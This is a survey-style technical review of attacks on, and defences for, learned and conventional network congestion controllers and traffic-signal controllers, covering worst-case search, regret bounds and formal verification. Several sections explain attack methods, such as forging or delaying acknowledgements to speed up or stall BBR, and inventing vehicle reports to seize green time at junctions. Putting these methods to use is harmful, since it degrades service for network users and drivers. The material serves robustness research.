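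The ranking also depends on ignoring delay. Canopy had the longest queueing delay on all six traces, and Orca came next on five and practically tied with Illinois on the sixth. On the trace aimed at Cubic, data waited in the queue for 79 milliseconds with Canopy, 72 with Orca and 44 with Cubic. The agent wasn't trying to maximise delay, so this is not a proper test of delay. Chen and colleagues justify the focus on utilisation partly by saying that round-trip times are usually much longer than queueing delays, but that isn't true in their emulated network, which has a link delay of 10 milliseconds.

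The size of a loss can also mislead. Illinois lost more than twice as many points as Canopy because it started from 98.7%, and its worst result was only 2.5 points below Canopy's. LP is designed to give way to other traffic, so its sharp cuts are partly intended.

Two learned controllers are also a small sample. A separate search found conditions in which Sage, another learned controller, performed far worse than was achievable. None of these tests measured how a controller shares a link with others. However, Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning often share bandwidth unfairly, particularly in networks unlike those they trained on.

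*CCLab* is still useful evidence against assuming that a hand-written controller is safer. When link capacity swung sharply, Orca and Canopy used more of it than the conventional designs did at their worst.

### Retraining Orca on hostile traces

Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They continued training the existing Orca model, picking a hostile trace with probability 0.2 and an ordinary one otherwise. Utilisation on the trace aimed at Orca rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, above Canopy's 86.67%, and queueing delay fell slightly.

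The performance loss under ordinary conditions is harder to determine. In the main results, utilisation on random traces fell from 95.58% to 94.65%. In the comparison of different mixing probabilities, utilisation at the same setting was 90.82%, a drop of nearly five points. On the simulated ordinary traces, utilisation improved by a point, but queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

The results of retraining depend heavily on the mixing probability. At 0.1, the retrained Orca did worse on the hostile trace than before retraining, at 80.1%. At 0.8, it did well on that trace but used only 34% of the bandwidth on random traces. An operator who copied the method with a different proportion could therefore get an almost useless controller. The reported improvement was also measured on a trace designed against the old Orca, whereas an adaptive attacker would train a new agent against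 the retrained version.

### Attacks that travel in the packets

Orca, a congestion controller, computes its neural network's inputs inside the sender, so an outside attacker can't edit them and usually can't read them either. In image classification, by contrast, the attacker normally has the image. *Good Learning, Bad Performance* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed around this obstacle. It automatically estimates the controller's current state, then computes a perturbation for that state and applies it.

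An attacker can make such an estimate because the controller's measurements come from packets that cross the network. Anyone who watches the data and the acknowledgements can calculate roughly the same throughput, delay and loss. Yang and colleagues report that the attack cut average throughput by about 50%, increased latency more than 36-fold and increased packet loss by 45%. This is far more damage than *CCLab* reports for Orca or Canopy, but the set-ups differ too much to compare the figures directly.

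Conventional controllers are open to the same approach. In *aBBRate* (2020), Peterson, Jero and colleagues automated a search for attacks on BBR. They modelled BBR as a set of states, such as starting up, probing for bandwidth and recovering from a loss. Their program infers the current state from traffic alone, mainly from how much throughput changes between round trips. Each attack strategy pairs states with actions on acknowledgements, such as delaying them while BBR is probing. They tested each strategy on four virtual machines during a 100-megabyte transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second link.

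Of 30,297 strategies, 8,859 worked. Of these, 14 made BBR send faster, 4,025 made it slower and 4,820 stalled the transfer. Every successful strategy needed an attacker on the path who could read and alter the connection's packets, the same position from which a man in the middle can keep PCC from settling on a rate. The total may be slightly high because the program labelled a transfer "slower" if it took over two standard deviations longer than the average of 20 normal transfers. If transfer times follow a normal distribution, about 2% of harmless strategies, or several hundred, would cross that line by chance. The attacks are real, though, because Peterson and colleagues sorted them into five classes and ran each class 100 times.

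The attack that speeds BBR up exploits its bandwidth probe. Once every eight round trips, BBR sends 25% faster than its current estimate to see whether the path can carry more. The attacker acknowledges data before it has arrived and hides any losses, so the probe always appears to succeed. BBR raises its estimate by 25% and does the same again eight round trips later. Starting from 6 megabits per second, the rate after $n$ probes is

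$$6 \times 1.25^{\,n}.$$

The early acknowledgements also cut the apparent round-trip time from 20 to 10 milliseconds, so BBR probes every 80 milliseconds. After 13 probes, which take just over a second, BBR is sending at 109 megabits per second, more than the link can carry.

In the opposite attack, the attacker delays acknowledgements by a fixed time. BBR's bandwidth estimate falls, BBR slows down, and the next estimate is lower still. New Reno, an older controller that reacts to losses, also slows down but then holds a steady rate. BBR's different way of measuring the path created weaknesses like this one, but it also protects BBR from three tricks known from attacks on loss-based controllers: duplicating acknowledgements, splitting them and sending them in bursts.

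An attacker who can drop packets can stop any connection, but Peterson and colleagues argue that this kind of stall is hard to detect because the connection stays open and keeps retransmitting. Linux would take more than 15 minutes to give up on it.

### Who could produce these conditions

The BBR attacks help show which of *CCLab*'s perturbations are realisable. To raise the minimum round-trip time, an attacker has to delay every packet, because a single prompt acknowledgement restores the true minimum. BBR keeps its minimum for ten seconds, so the attacker has to delay everything for at least that long. To lower the minimum, the attacker has to acknowledge data early. Peterson and colleagues' attack did this and halved the reading, taking it to the bottom of *CCLab*'s 50% range. An attacker who can only delay packets can't reach the lower half of that range.

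QUIC, a newer protocol, encrypts its acknowledgements, so an attacker on the path cannot forge them but can still delay them. Peterson and colleagues think any attempt to infer a path's properties from the packets it delivers may be inherently vulnerable to the delay attack.

An attacker might need less privilege to change the available bandwidth. Anyone who can send traffic over the same link can reduce the capacity left for others, and Chen and colleagues list competing traffic among the natural causes of such changes. However, their emulator sets the capacity directly, and they do not assume a deliberate attacker. A real attacker would need enough traffic to fill most of a 96 megabit-per-second link at the right moments, and that traffic would share the victim's queue and change the delays too. Nobody has shown in these tests that *CCLab*'s traces can be reproduced this way.

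A false-reading test helps a designer find a fragile signal, but a hostile-network test is better for judging whether a controller will cope once deployed.

### AdvNet: finding weaknesses in noisy tests

*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) generates hostile networks to find faults in controllers that people already use. It tests 27 implementations in the Linux kernel, all of them conventional.

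An environment in *AdvNet* consists of a queue size and a list of time intervals, each with a bandwidth, a latency and a duration. Bandwidth can range from 1 to 100 megabits per second, latency from 5 to 100 milliseconds, and duration from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of environments, keeps the most damaging, swaps segments between them and changes some values at random.

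To keep the search from choosing a network in which nothing could work, *AdvNet* scores the target controller against a reference:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}} - P_{\text{target}}}{\max(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{target}})},$$

where $P$ is performance, such as throughput. The reference can be the available bandwidth or another controller in the same environment. With another controller as the reference, a high score means that some existing program did much better there, so the target's poor result wasn't inevitable. This is close to regret, except that the reference need not be the best alternative.

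Real code gives different results each time, even in the same environment, because small differences in timing change what happens next. The highest of many measured scores is therefore likely to be too high. Suppose 100 environments all have a true score of 0.2, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest measured score will be around 0.45 on average, and the excess over 0.2 is due to noise. When Ahmed and colleagues re-tested the top-scoring environments, the scores fell.

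To reduce false readings, *AdvNet* runs each controller several times per environment during the search and takes the median. It reserves the last 10% of the time for the 25 best candidates, retesting them and discarding the lower half until five or fewer remain, then uses the remaining time to measure those. The reported score comes from a fresh test of the winner. The selection stage improved scores by 26%. The genetic algorithm beat random generation by 23% on average, so random testing alone finds a good part of the weakness.

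*AdvNet* compared 17 Linux controllers in all pairs, once for throughput alone and once for throughput and delay together. In 448 of the 544 cases, it found an environment where the target did worse than the reference. Ahmed and colleagues traced some of the failures to their causes. In one, the latency stays high for about a second and suddenly drops, so later packets overtake earlier ones. The sender retransmits a packet that was only late, and a fault in how the Linux kernel updates its acknowledgements eventually makes BBR time out. *AdvNet* couldn't reproduce this fault on a newer kernel. In another failure, BBR starts sending one packet at a time and doesn't recover before the test ends. BBR's developers acknowledged that this environment was a problem.

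On throughput alone, TCP LP was among the most robust of the 17 controllers in *AdvNet*, although it lost the most of any controller in *CCLab*. *AdvNet* varies latency as well as bandwidth, changes conditions more slowly, and compares LP with other controllers instead of with LP's own results on random traces. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Vegas scored above 0.9 on throughput against every reference, which means it got less than a tenth of the reference's throughput. When delay also counted, the ranking changed considerably, and a controller called CDG was the most robust.

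## Worst-case search for network controllers, and what can be proved

*AdvNet* compares a controller with one other program, so a network that defeats both doesn't count as a weakness. Regret instead uses the best alternative available in each scenario:

$$R(e) = J(\pi^\star_e; e) - J(\pi; e).$$

Here $e$ is a scenario, such as a link's capacity over 50 seconds, $J(\pi; e)$ is the total reward that the controller $\pi$ can expect in it, and $\pi^\star_e$ is the best reference policy for that scenario. An invented example with scores out of 100 shows the difference:

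| Scenario | Controller | Best reference | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The link drops 40% of packets throughout | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Capacity falls for a second, then returns | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Capacity stays constant | 92 | 94 | 2 |

A search for the lowest score finds the lossy link, where even the best reference scores only 15, while a search for the highest regret finds the brief fall in capacity, where the controller scores 50 points less than another program would have.

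Regret measures only the part of an attacker's damage that a better controller would have avoided. Someone who can make a link drop 40% of its packets hurts its users whichever controller they run, and regret does not include that unavoidable harm.

### Searching over networks instead of inputs

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki describe ReGuard in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. This Princeton system searches for high-regret scenarios, then adds rules to protect the controller in those scenarios. They applied it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve, which picks the bitrate for each segment of a streamed video; Sage, a congestion controller; and Park, a load balancer that assigns incoming jobs to servers.

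A tester could instead run a gradient attack on Sage's 69 inputs, but changing them independently can produce impossible combinations. Hè and colleagues give the example of near-capacity throughput with severe, persistent loss. Suppose a 100-megabit link delivers 95 megabits per second while 30% of packets are lost. The sender must then be transmitting about 136 megabits per second, and its own records would show that rate. If the excess traffic were causing the losses, the queue would also be full and round trips would be long. If an attack alters only the throughput and loss readings, they will contradict the other inputs. Changing even one input can create a contradiction, such as a minimum round-trip time that is higher than the current one.

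ReGuard avoids this by changing the network and letting the controller measure the result. It runs two searches, one inside the other:

1. The outer search is a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the conditions at each step. For Sage, these are bandwidth, loss and delay. The agent's reward is based on the controller's regret, so it gains little from conditions that defeat every controller.
2. The inner search finds the strongest reference for the scenario. For Sage, it runs BBR, Cubic and NewReno on the same network and takes the best. For Park, it uses three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest.

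Sage and the controllers it is compared with each run in a separate copy of the emulated network, so their packets never share a queue. The link changes at the same moment in every copy. If the copies lose synchronization, ReGuard ends the comparison early.

For Pensieve, ReGuard instead computes the reference by trying all $6^K$ sequences of bitrates for the next $K$ segments, using the bandwidth that the scenario will actually provide. A real video player can't know future bandwidth, so some of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable in practice.

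### The bound on worst-case regret

ReGuard can't compute regret exactly, because its references may not be the best possible. Let $\hat{R}(e)$ be the regret it computes with the references it has, and let $\delta(e)$ be the amount by which they fall short of the best reference in scenario $e$. A weaker reference can only make regret look smaller, so $\hat{R}(e) \le R(e) \le \hat{R}(e) + \delta(e)$. Let $\tilde{e}$ be the scenario that the search returns, and suppose its computed regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest computed regret anywhere. If $e^\star$ is the true worst case, then

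$$R(\tilde{e}) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(\tilde{e}) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(e^\star) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; R(e^\star) - \delta(e^\star) - \varepsilon.$$

In the invented example, the true worst case has a regret of 50. If the available references reach only 80 there instead of 90, then $\delta = 10$ and the computed regret is 40. A search that returns another scenario with a computed regret of 35 has $\varepsilon = 5$. By the formula, the returned scenario's true regret is at least $50 - 10 - 5 = 35$.

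Hè and colleagues call the result a certified lower bound on the worst case. Any scenario the operator accepts as feasible gives such a bound, even one found by chance, because the worst case must be at least as bad as the controller's loss there. The theorem also limits how much worse the true worst case could be, but this limit depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The experiments establish neither, and Hè and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any particular learning algorithm achieves a given $\varepsilon$. An operator can therefore rely on the lower bound but not on the theorem's limit.

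The size of $\delta$ also depends on what counts as an alternative. If only BBR, Cubic and NewReno count, $\delta$ is zero by definition, apart from measurement noise, but it could be large if any conceivable controller counts. The bound applies only to one fixed controller and to the conditions the operator allowed the search to use. It doesn't cover forged acknowledgements or false readings.

### What the search found

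The table compares the average gap in ReGuard's scenarios with the gap that the best rival search method found.

| Controller | ReGuard | Best rival search | Ordinary conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sage | 63.8% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| Park | 43.5% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 4.84 | 4.00 | 1.09 |

Hè and colleagues summarise these results as performance 43 to 64% worse than achievable, but that range covers only Park and Sage. Pensieve's gap is given on a logarithmic scale because its penalty for interrupted playback has no upper limit. Among the rival methods, random testing did best on both Sage and Pensieve, beating three purpose-built search methods. Testers should therefore include random search as a baseline.

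In one scenario, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's. Sage fails mainly because it recovers slowly after capacity drops. When a link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to get back to half its earlier size. BBR also cut its window but regained half of it within 50 milliseconds. That fast rebound is right only if capacity returns soon, because BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets over the next second, and a link at 5 megabits per second would need more than two seconds to deliver that many.

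Park's fault is easier to recognise. In the high-regret workloads, which contained many small jobs, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% in ordinary workloads. At least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

Pensieve selected higher bitrates than the connection could carry, averaging 466 kilobits per second while the reference averaged 304. But bandwidth in these scenarios fell as low as 0.001 megabits per second. At that speed, a typical four-second segment would take 20 minutes to download at the lowest bitrate and nearly five hours at the highest. Few viewers would wait that long, so an operator could exclude such conditions from the search, which would probably shrink Pensieve's gap a great deal.

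### Rules that override the controller

ReGuard corrects the controller's actions with rules instead of retraining it. It compares the controller's actions with the reference's in the high-regret scenarios and labels each state "abstain", "back off" or "push harder". A rule-learning program then finds conditions that predict the label from what the controller can observe. One rule makes Sage slightly more aggressive when losses have just surged, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter of its normal range and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. For Pensieve the rules limit the choice of bitrates, and for Park they exclude some servers.

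The first set of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. Park's figure is based on a starting gap of 43.5%, but the same paper's comparison of protection methods starts from 33.5%, which would make the reduction 73%. Performance under ordinary conditions improved slightly for all three.

Retraining did worse overall than the rules. Fine-tuning Sage on all the hard scenarios cut its normalised gap on ReGuard's scenarios from 0.288 to 0.141, but raised the gap under ordinary conditions from 0.009 to 0.136. The rules cut the gap on ReGuard's scenarios to 0.058.

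An attacker who knew about the rules would look for scenarios that they miss. Hè and colleagues partly tested the rules against such an attacker by running the search again on the protected controller, learning new rules from all the evidence so far, and repeating. Sage's average gap fell from 63.8% to 15.3%, then to 3.8%, where it stayed. This test is more thorough than those applied to most defences, but every round used the same search method. The smaller gap could mean that Sage has fewer weaknesses or that this method can no longer find them, and nobody can tell which without knowing $\varepsilon$.

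The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the rules by manipulating the measurements they use. Someone on the path could drop some packets and acknowledge others early, so that losses look high and round trips look short. That might trigger the "push harder" rule on a path that can't carry more traffic. Each correction is small, but Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, so the corrections could add up. Hè and colleagues did not test such an attack.

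### Proving a property of the neural network

A search can miss a bad case, whereas formal verification can prove that none exists for a stated property and region of inputs. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska applied formal verification to Pensieve in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, published at the INFOCOM networking conference in 2021.

Pensieve's neural network consists of units that each calculate a weighted sum $v$ of their inputs, then output $v$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier can describe such a unit with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable $z$:

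$$y - s = v, \qquad y, s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \Rightarrow s = 0, \qquad z = 0 \Rightarrow y = 0.$$

The output is $y$, and $s$ takes up the difference when $v$ is negative. If $v = 2$, the only solution is $y = 2$ and $s = 0$. If $v = -3$, it is $y = 0$ and $s = 3$. The tester writes these constraints for every unit, then adds the limits of the input region and the negation of the property. A standard optimisation program searches for a solution. Any solution gives an input that breaks the property, and if none exists, the property holds for every input in the region. The search is difficult because $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of $z$ to rule out.

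This method can measure how much influence an attacker needs. In one state where Pensieve's choice between bitrates was close, an attacker needed to be able to change every input by 4.2% of its range to alter the decision. An attacker who could reach only the throughput and download-time readings needed 6.2%, and one who could reach only the latest value of each needed 10.4%. In a steadier state, the three figures were 8.1%, 20.0% and 34.2%. No attack below these thresholds can change the corresponding decision, which a failed gradient attack could not prove.

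Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve almost never chose a bitrate of 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues also proved that this bitrate is never the top-ranked choice when the last four throughput measurements are exactly 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. The version they studied may still pick it occasionally, because it chooses at random according to the network's probabilities.

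*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) covers wider input regions than earlier work. It compares two copies of the same network, one of which receives a slightly altered input. This can show, for example, whether a small rise in measured throughput ever makes Pensieve lower the bitrate by three levels or more. The verifier returns "safe" or "unsafe", or times out after ten minutes.

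For Pensieve, the verifier returned an answer to most questions when each input stayed within the middle 80% of its range, but it timed out on many more over the full range. Pensieve has 25 inputs, and even without counting the six that list the available bitrates, the restricted region is only about 1.4% of the full input volume ($0.8^{19}$). It leaves out all the extreme readings, where an attacker might well push the controller.

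The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. Changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29. The network was lightly loaded, so the harm might be small, but ordinary measurement noise could cause such a jump.

A version of Pensieve with about a quarter of the parameters earned nearly the same reward, and verification left about 45% fewer questions about it unanswered, so choosing a smaller network can make verification easier. Some properties that held at one stage of training failed after more training, so an operator who updates a controller has to verify it again.

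### Why the closed loop is hard to verify

All these proofs concern one decision at a time. A property of the whole run, such as "the video never stalls", also depends on how each decision changes the next measurement. *Bounded model checking* handles this by linking several steps together. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses a formula of this kind, shown here without the limits on individual inputs:

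$$I(x_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-2} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} Q(N(x_i)).$$

$I$ describes the allowed starting inputs, $T$ describes which input can follow which, $N$ is the neural network and $Q$ is the property its output must have. The verifier needs a copy of the network for each of the $k$ steps, so the number of combinations can grow from $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$. In k-induction, the verifier also tries to extend the result beyond $k$ steps by proving that whenever the property has held for $k$ steps in a row, it holds at the next one.

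The transition rule $T$ is another obstacle. For congestion control, it has to describe how the sending rate fills queues, how queues cause delay and loss, and what other traffic is doing. Hè and colleagues consider an accurate model too difficult to build for a system as complex as Sage, so ReGuard runs the network instead of describing it in logic. Zangooei and colleagues avoid needing $T$ by checking every input in a region, regardless of how the system reached it. Their proofs therefore hold for any network but can't show the combined effect of a series of individually acceptable decisions.

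### Verification during training

When a finished controller fails verification, the designer still has to work out how to fix it. Canopy instead uses the verifier's result as part of the training reward. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe the method under its earlier name in *C3*. They started from Orca and trained versions for two properties. For performance, the window should not grow when queueing delay has been high for several steps, and should not shrink when it has been low. For robustness, a 5% error in the delay reading should change the window by no more than 1%.

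The verifier passes a range of delays through the neural network and calculates an interval that must contain every possible output. This is fast, but the interval can be too wide. Suppose a network copies its input $x$ into two units and subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 because it treats the two copies as unrelated. Splitting the range into five equal pieces narrows this to −0.2 to 0.2. Canopy uses five pieces in training and 50 in testing.

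The training reward depends on how much of the interval satisfies the property. If the window must not grow and the verifier finds that it could change by anything from −6 to +4 packets, the score is 0.6. Training then maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{Orca}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{verifier}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$ in the version that performed best. The extra checks cut training speed to about a fifth of Orca's.

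The verifier could prove the robustness property in full at 44 to 70% of time steps for Canopy, compared with less than 5% for Orca. At the other steps, Canopy may have broken the property, or the interval may have been too wide for a proof. With random errors of up to 5% in the delay reading, Canopy's utilisation fell by at most 2% and Orca's by up to 18%. The performance property reduced bandwidth use on highly variable links with large buffers, where Canopy used 7.5% less than Orca.

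These proofs also concern the measured delay, which an attacker may control. An attacker who delays packets can make this measurement high, and Canopy is then guaranteed not to increase its window wherever the performance property holds.

### Sage's failure and Orca's robustness

Sage's 94% shortfall and Chen and colleagues' finding that learned controllers are generally more robust than conventional ones come from different tests. Chen and colleagues tested Orca and Canopy, not Sage, and compared each controller's utilisation with its own results on random traces. Hè and colleagues compared Sage with the best of three rivals, using a reward that also counted delay and loss. Chen and colleagues varied only network capacity, up to 96 megabits per second, while ReGuard could also change loss and delay, and capacity fell by 145 megabits per second in one step.

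Orca's design may also protect it. Its neural network can only multiply Cubic's window by a factor between one quarter and four, so the ordinary TCP code limits how far the neural network can go wrong. Still, Yang and colleagues found a trace on which Orca kept its window below 50 packets while Cubic's code computed a window of more than 100.

Conventional controllers can fail just as badly, as Vegas did in *AdvNet*'s tests. Hè and colleagues did not run ReGuard against BBR or Cubic, so an operator choosing between Sage and BBR would need to run the same search on both.

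## Traffic signals that rely on reports from vehicles

A traffic-signal controller that counts cars by radio depends on what the cars report, unlike a congestion controller, which takes its own measurements, so that an attacker has to interfere with the network or the packets to mislead it.

### From queue lengths to a green light

A phase is a set of movements through a junction that can have green at the same time without conflict. The controller in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, a preprint of October 2026 by Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, picks one of eight phases every ten seconds. Its input is 16 numbers: the queue length in each of eight lanes, and how long the car at the front of each queue has waited. The software divides queue lengths by 40 vehicles and waits by 200 seconds to put them on similar scales. A small neural network scores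 each phase, and the highest-scoring phase gets the green. Keeping the same phase gives it ten more seconds of green, while switching to another uses three of the ten seconds for yellow.

In training, the reward after each interval is

$$r_t = \frac{W_{t-1} - W_t}{200} + \frac{Q_{t-1} - Q_t}{40},$$

where $W$ is the total wait of the cars at the front of the queues, in seconds, and $Q$ is the total number of queueing cars. If $W$ falls from 120 to 80 and $Q$ from 30 to 26, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A green usually clears more cars from a long queue than from a short one, so the network learns to favour approaches that report long queues. The reports in training are accurate, so it never learns to discount one.

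Cities have traditionally counted cars with sensors they own, such as wire loops under the road. An outsider can falsify the count only by tampering with the city's equipment or putting a real vehicle on the loop. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a roadside unit estimates the queues from these messages. The messages give much more detail than a loop, but they come from transmitters that drivers own, so a driver may be able to falsify them without touching the city's equipment.

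As with Pytheas, digital signatures do not solve this, because a certified car can sign a false position. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, assumed that the signature scheme planned for US roads works perfectly. Their attacker uses one certified car under its true identity and falsifies only its reported speed and location.

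### A false queue at a junction in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne and ran each attack with eight random seeds for the traffic. The attacker is on one approach, which has two lanes. It can read the queues and waits in those lanes and the phase that the lights are showing. It can only increase the two queue lengths. If these are the first two of the 16 entries, the feasible set is

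$$C = \{\delta : 0 \le \delta_1, \delta_2 \le \epsilon,\;\; \delta_3 = \dots = \delta_{16} = 0\}.$$

The limit applies to the scaled queue lengths, so $\epsilon = 0.5$ allows $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ false vehicles per lane, or 40 across the two lanes. The most detailed comparison uses $\epsilon = 0.25$, which allows 10 per lane, or 20 in total.

These restrictions reflect what an attacker with a roadside transmitter could do, which is invent cars but not erase other people's cars or write the reports for a different road. How hard it is to invent 20 cars depends on the equipment. If one unit reports the total for the approach, an attacker who has hacked it needs only one inflated number, but if the roadside unit counts individual cars, the attacker needs a false identity for each one. Saleh and colleagues leave this open and do not claim that one certified car can pass for ten.

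With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. The attacker's approach received 66% of the green time, up from 46%. The lights changed phase in 54% of intervals, down from 82%, and were yellow 16% of the time, down from 25%. The junction therefore had more green time than before, and the longer waits did not come from extra switching.

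The attack also worked in lighter and heavier traffic. Twenty false vehicles per lane added 18 seconds to the average wait at 80% of normal demand, 22 seconds at normal demand and 18 seconds at 120%.

The particular controller matters more. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way, and ten false vehicles per lane raised their average wait from 5.4 seconds to 11.9. The worst of the five reached 13.3 seconds, whereas the controller behind the detailed results reached 15.4. Those results therefore probably overstate the damage to a typical controller. (The preprint's own list of limitations still describes this retraining test as future work.)

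### How much the attacker's knowledge adds

The table compares attackers who know different amounts about the controller. The waits are averages over the whole junction, in seconds.

| Attacker | Knowledge used | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | None | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate | Own approach and the current phase | 15.4 | 27.2 |
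| Always reports the maximum | None | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| White-box, realisable changes only | The controller's parameters | 17.0 | – |
| White-box, any change within $\epsilon$ | The controller's parameters | 56.4 | – |

The two white-box figures come from a separate set of ten runs, in which the surrogate attack reached 16.4 seconds. The difference between 16.4 and 17.0 seconds is within the noise. An attacker who knows nothing about the controller and always claims the longest queue allowed does about as much damage as one who has a full copy of it.

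Knowledge adds so little because the attacker has almost nothing to decide. It controls two numbers, can only raise them, and does the most harm by raising them a lot. The gradient attack takes ten steps, each using 15% of the budget, so a number whose gradient stays positive reaches its limit on the seventh step. The result is the same maximum report that an attacker without this knowledge sends from the start.

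Saleh and colleagues attribute the weaker result of random inflation to its lack of structure, but the reason may be that it reports fewer cars. If the random attacker picks evenly between zero and a limit of 20 cars per lane, it reports ten on average. Its result of 16.2 seconds is close to what the surrogate achieves with a limit of ten.

The last attacker in the table can change all 16 numbers in either direction, so it can hide a real queue on one road while inventing one on another. If the same limit applies to the waiting times, it can also change each one by up to 50 seconds. The resulting 56.4 seconds is well above the 38.9 seconds of a fixed timer at the same junction. An assessor who ran only this attack would conclude that a city expecting attacks is better off with the timer, but none of the realisable attacks supports that conclusion.

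Which attacks are realisable depends on the assumed adversary. Someone who took over the roadside unit could change all 16 numbers. A group with transmitters on all four approaches could inflate eight queue lengths, a case Saleh and colleagues did not test. Their unrestricted attacker, unlike their realisable one, can both lower numbers and change those for the other approaches, so the experiment can't show which ability accounts for most of the 39-second gap.

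The 17 seconds is also not a proven maximum for a realisable attack, because the gradient attacks all target the controller's next decision. An attacker trained to maximise waiting over the whole run might do better, but probably not by much, since it can set only two numbers.

The surrogate is still of some use, because an attacker using it altered the report at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, which leaves a detector fewer altered reports to find. There is a limit to how few decisions the attacker can target, since a rule that attacked only the 4% of decisions it classified as critical left the average wait at 5.2 seconds. Saleh and colleagues also say that a surrogate lets the attacker choose between disrupting the junction and getting a green light for itself. Their evidence for this is thin, because they do not report separate results for the two goals, and the fixed maximum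 report, which needs no surrogate, also shifted the delay onto the other approaches.

### Colluding cars in Monaco

An earlier study of selfish drivers, *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021), simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, where learned controllers ran the signals at 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles colluded. At each decision, a colluding car could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles, and the group used reinforcement learning to choose each car's report. The colluding cars knew nothing about the controllers' policies, but they could observe traffic at the next junction and exchange messages with each other.

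| What the 30 cars report | Their average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vehicle each (honest) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Ten vehicles each, always | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number chosen by the trained group | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

The simple rule of always claiming to be ten vehicles saved about 94% as much time as the trained group did. Qu and colleagues designed their training to handle a conflict that this rule ignores, in which two colluding cars reach the same junction and want different phases. The average saving per car shrank as the group grew, so the conflict is real, but coordination increased the saving by less than a second per car.

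The 30 colluding cars saved about 14 seconds each, or seven minutes in total, while the other 463 vehicles lost nearly 16 seconds each, or about two hours in total. The estimate of the loss is rough because the other vehicles' wait varied a great deal between the five random selections of colluding cars.

### A controller that engineers wrote

Chen and colleagues attacked I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses no machine learning. It predicts when each car will arrive and calculates the green-light schedule that minimizes total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it cut delay by 26.6%. In simulation, the most damaging false data from one car, found by trying every possibility, raised I-SIG's total delay by an average of 68%. Combined with the 26.6% reduction, that makes the delay $0.734 \times 1.68 \approx 1.23$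 times what it would be without I-SIG.

The roadside computer has only a few seconds to plan, so by default I-SIG looks two stages ahead and gives each direction one turn. This shortcut creates the weakness, because the plan must serve every reported car in that turn. A false report of a car arriving very late therefore holds the green for as long as the rules permit, while everyone else waits. When Chen and colleagues set I-SIG to plan five stages ahead, the average damage fell to 11.5%.

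An attacker has more to learn here than at the Cologne junction. The attacker can claim any of 131 arrival times in any of eight phases, for a total of 1,048 possible false reports. But an attacker who understands the shortcut needs to try only about four of them to do as much harm as an exhaustive search.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, attacked I-SIG without access to its code. They trained a surrogate made of decision trees on 30 simulated hours of radio messages and signal timings. The surrogate was accurate enough that total delay rose by only 1.5% when it ran the signals. They then searched for the false data that would change the predicted timings the most. One false car raised delay by 19%, and several raised it by 23%. Both increases are far below 68%, and knowing the code may explain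 part of the difference. The two simulations also used different traffic, and the false data that changes the timings most doesn't necessarily cause the most delay.

I-SIG has another weakness that will last until nearly all cars have radios. It estimates how many cars without radios are queueing by finding the farthest stopped car with a radio and assuming that the lane is full up to that point, with one car every 6.56 metres. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres back on an empty lane therefore adds about 30 cars to the count.

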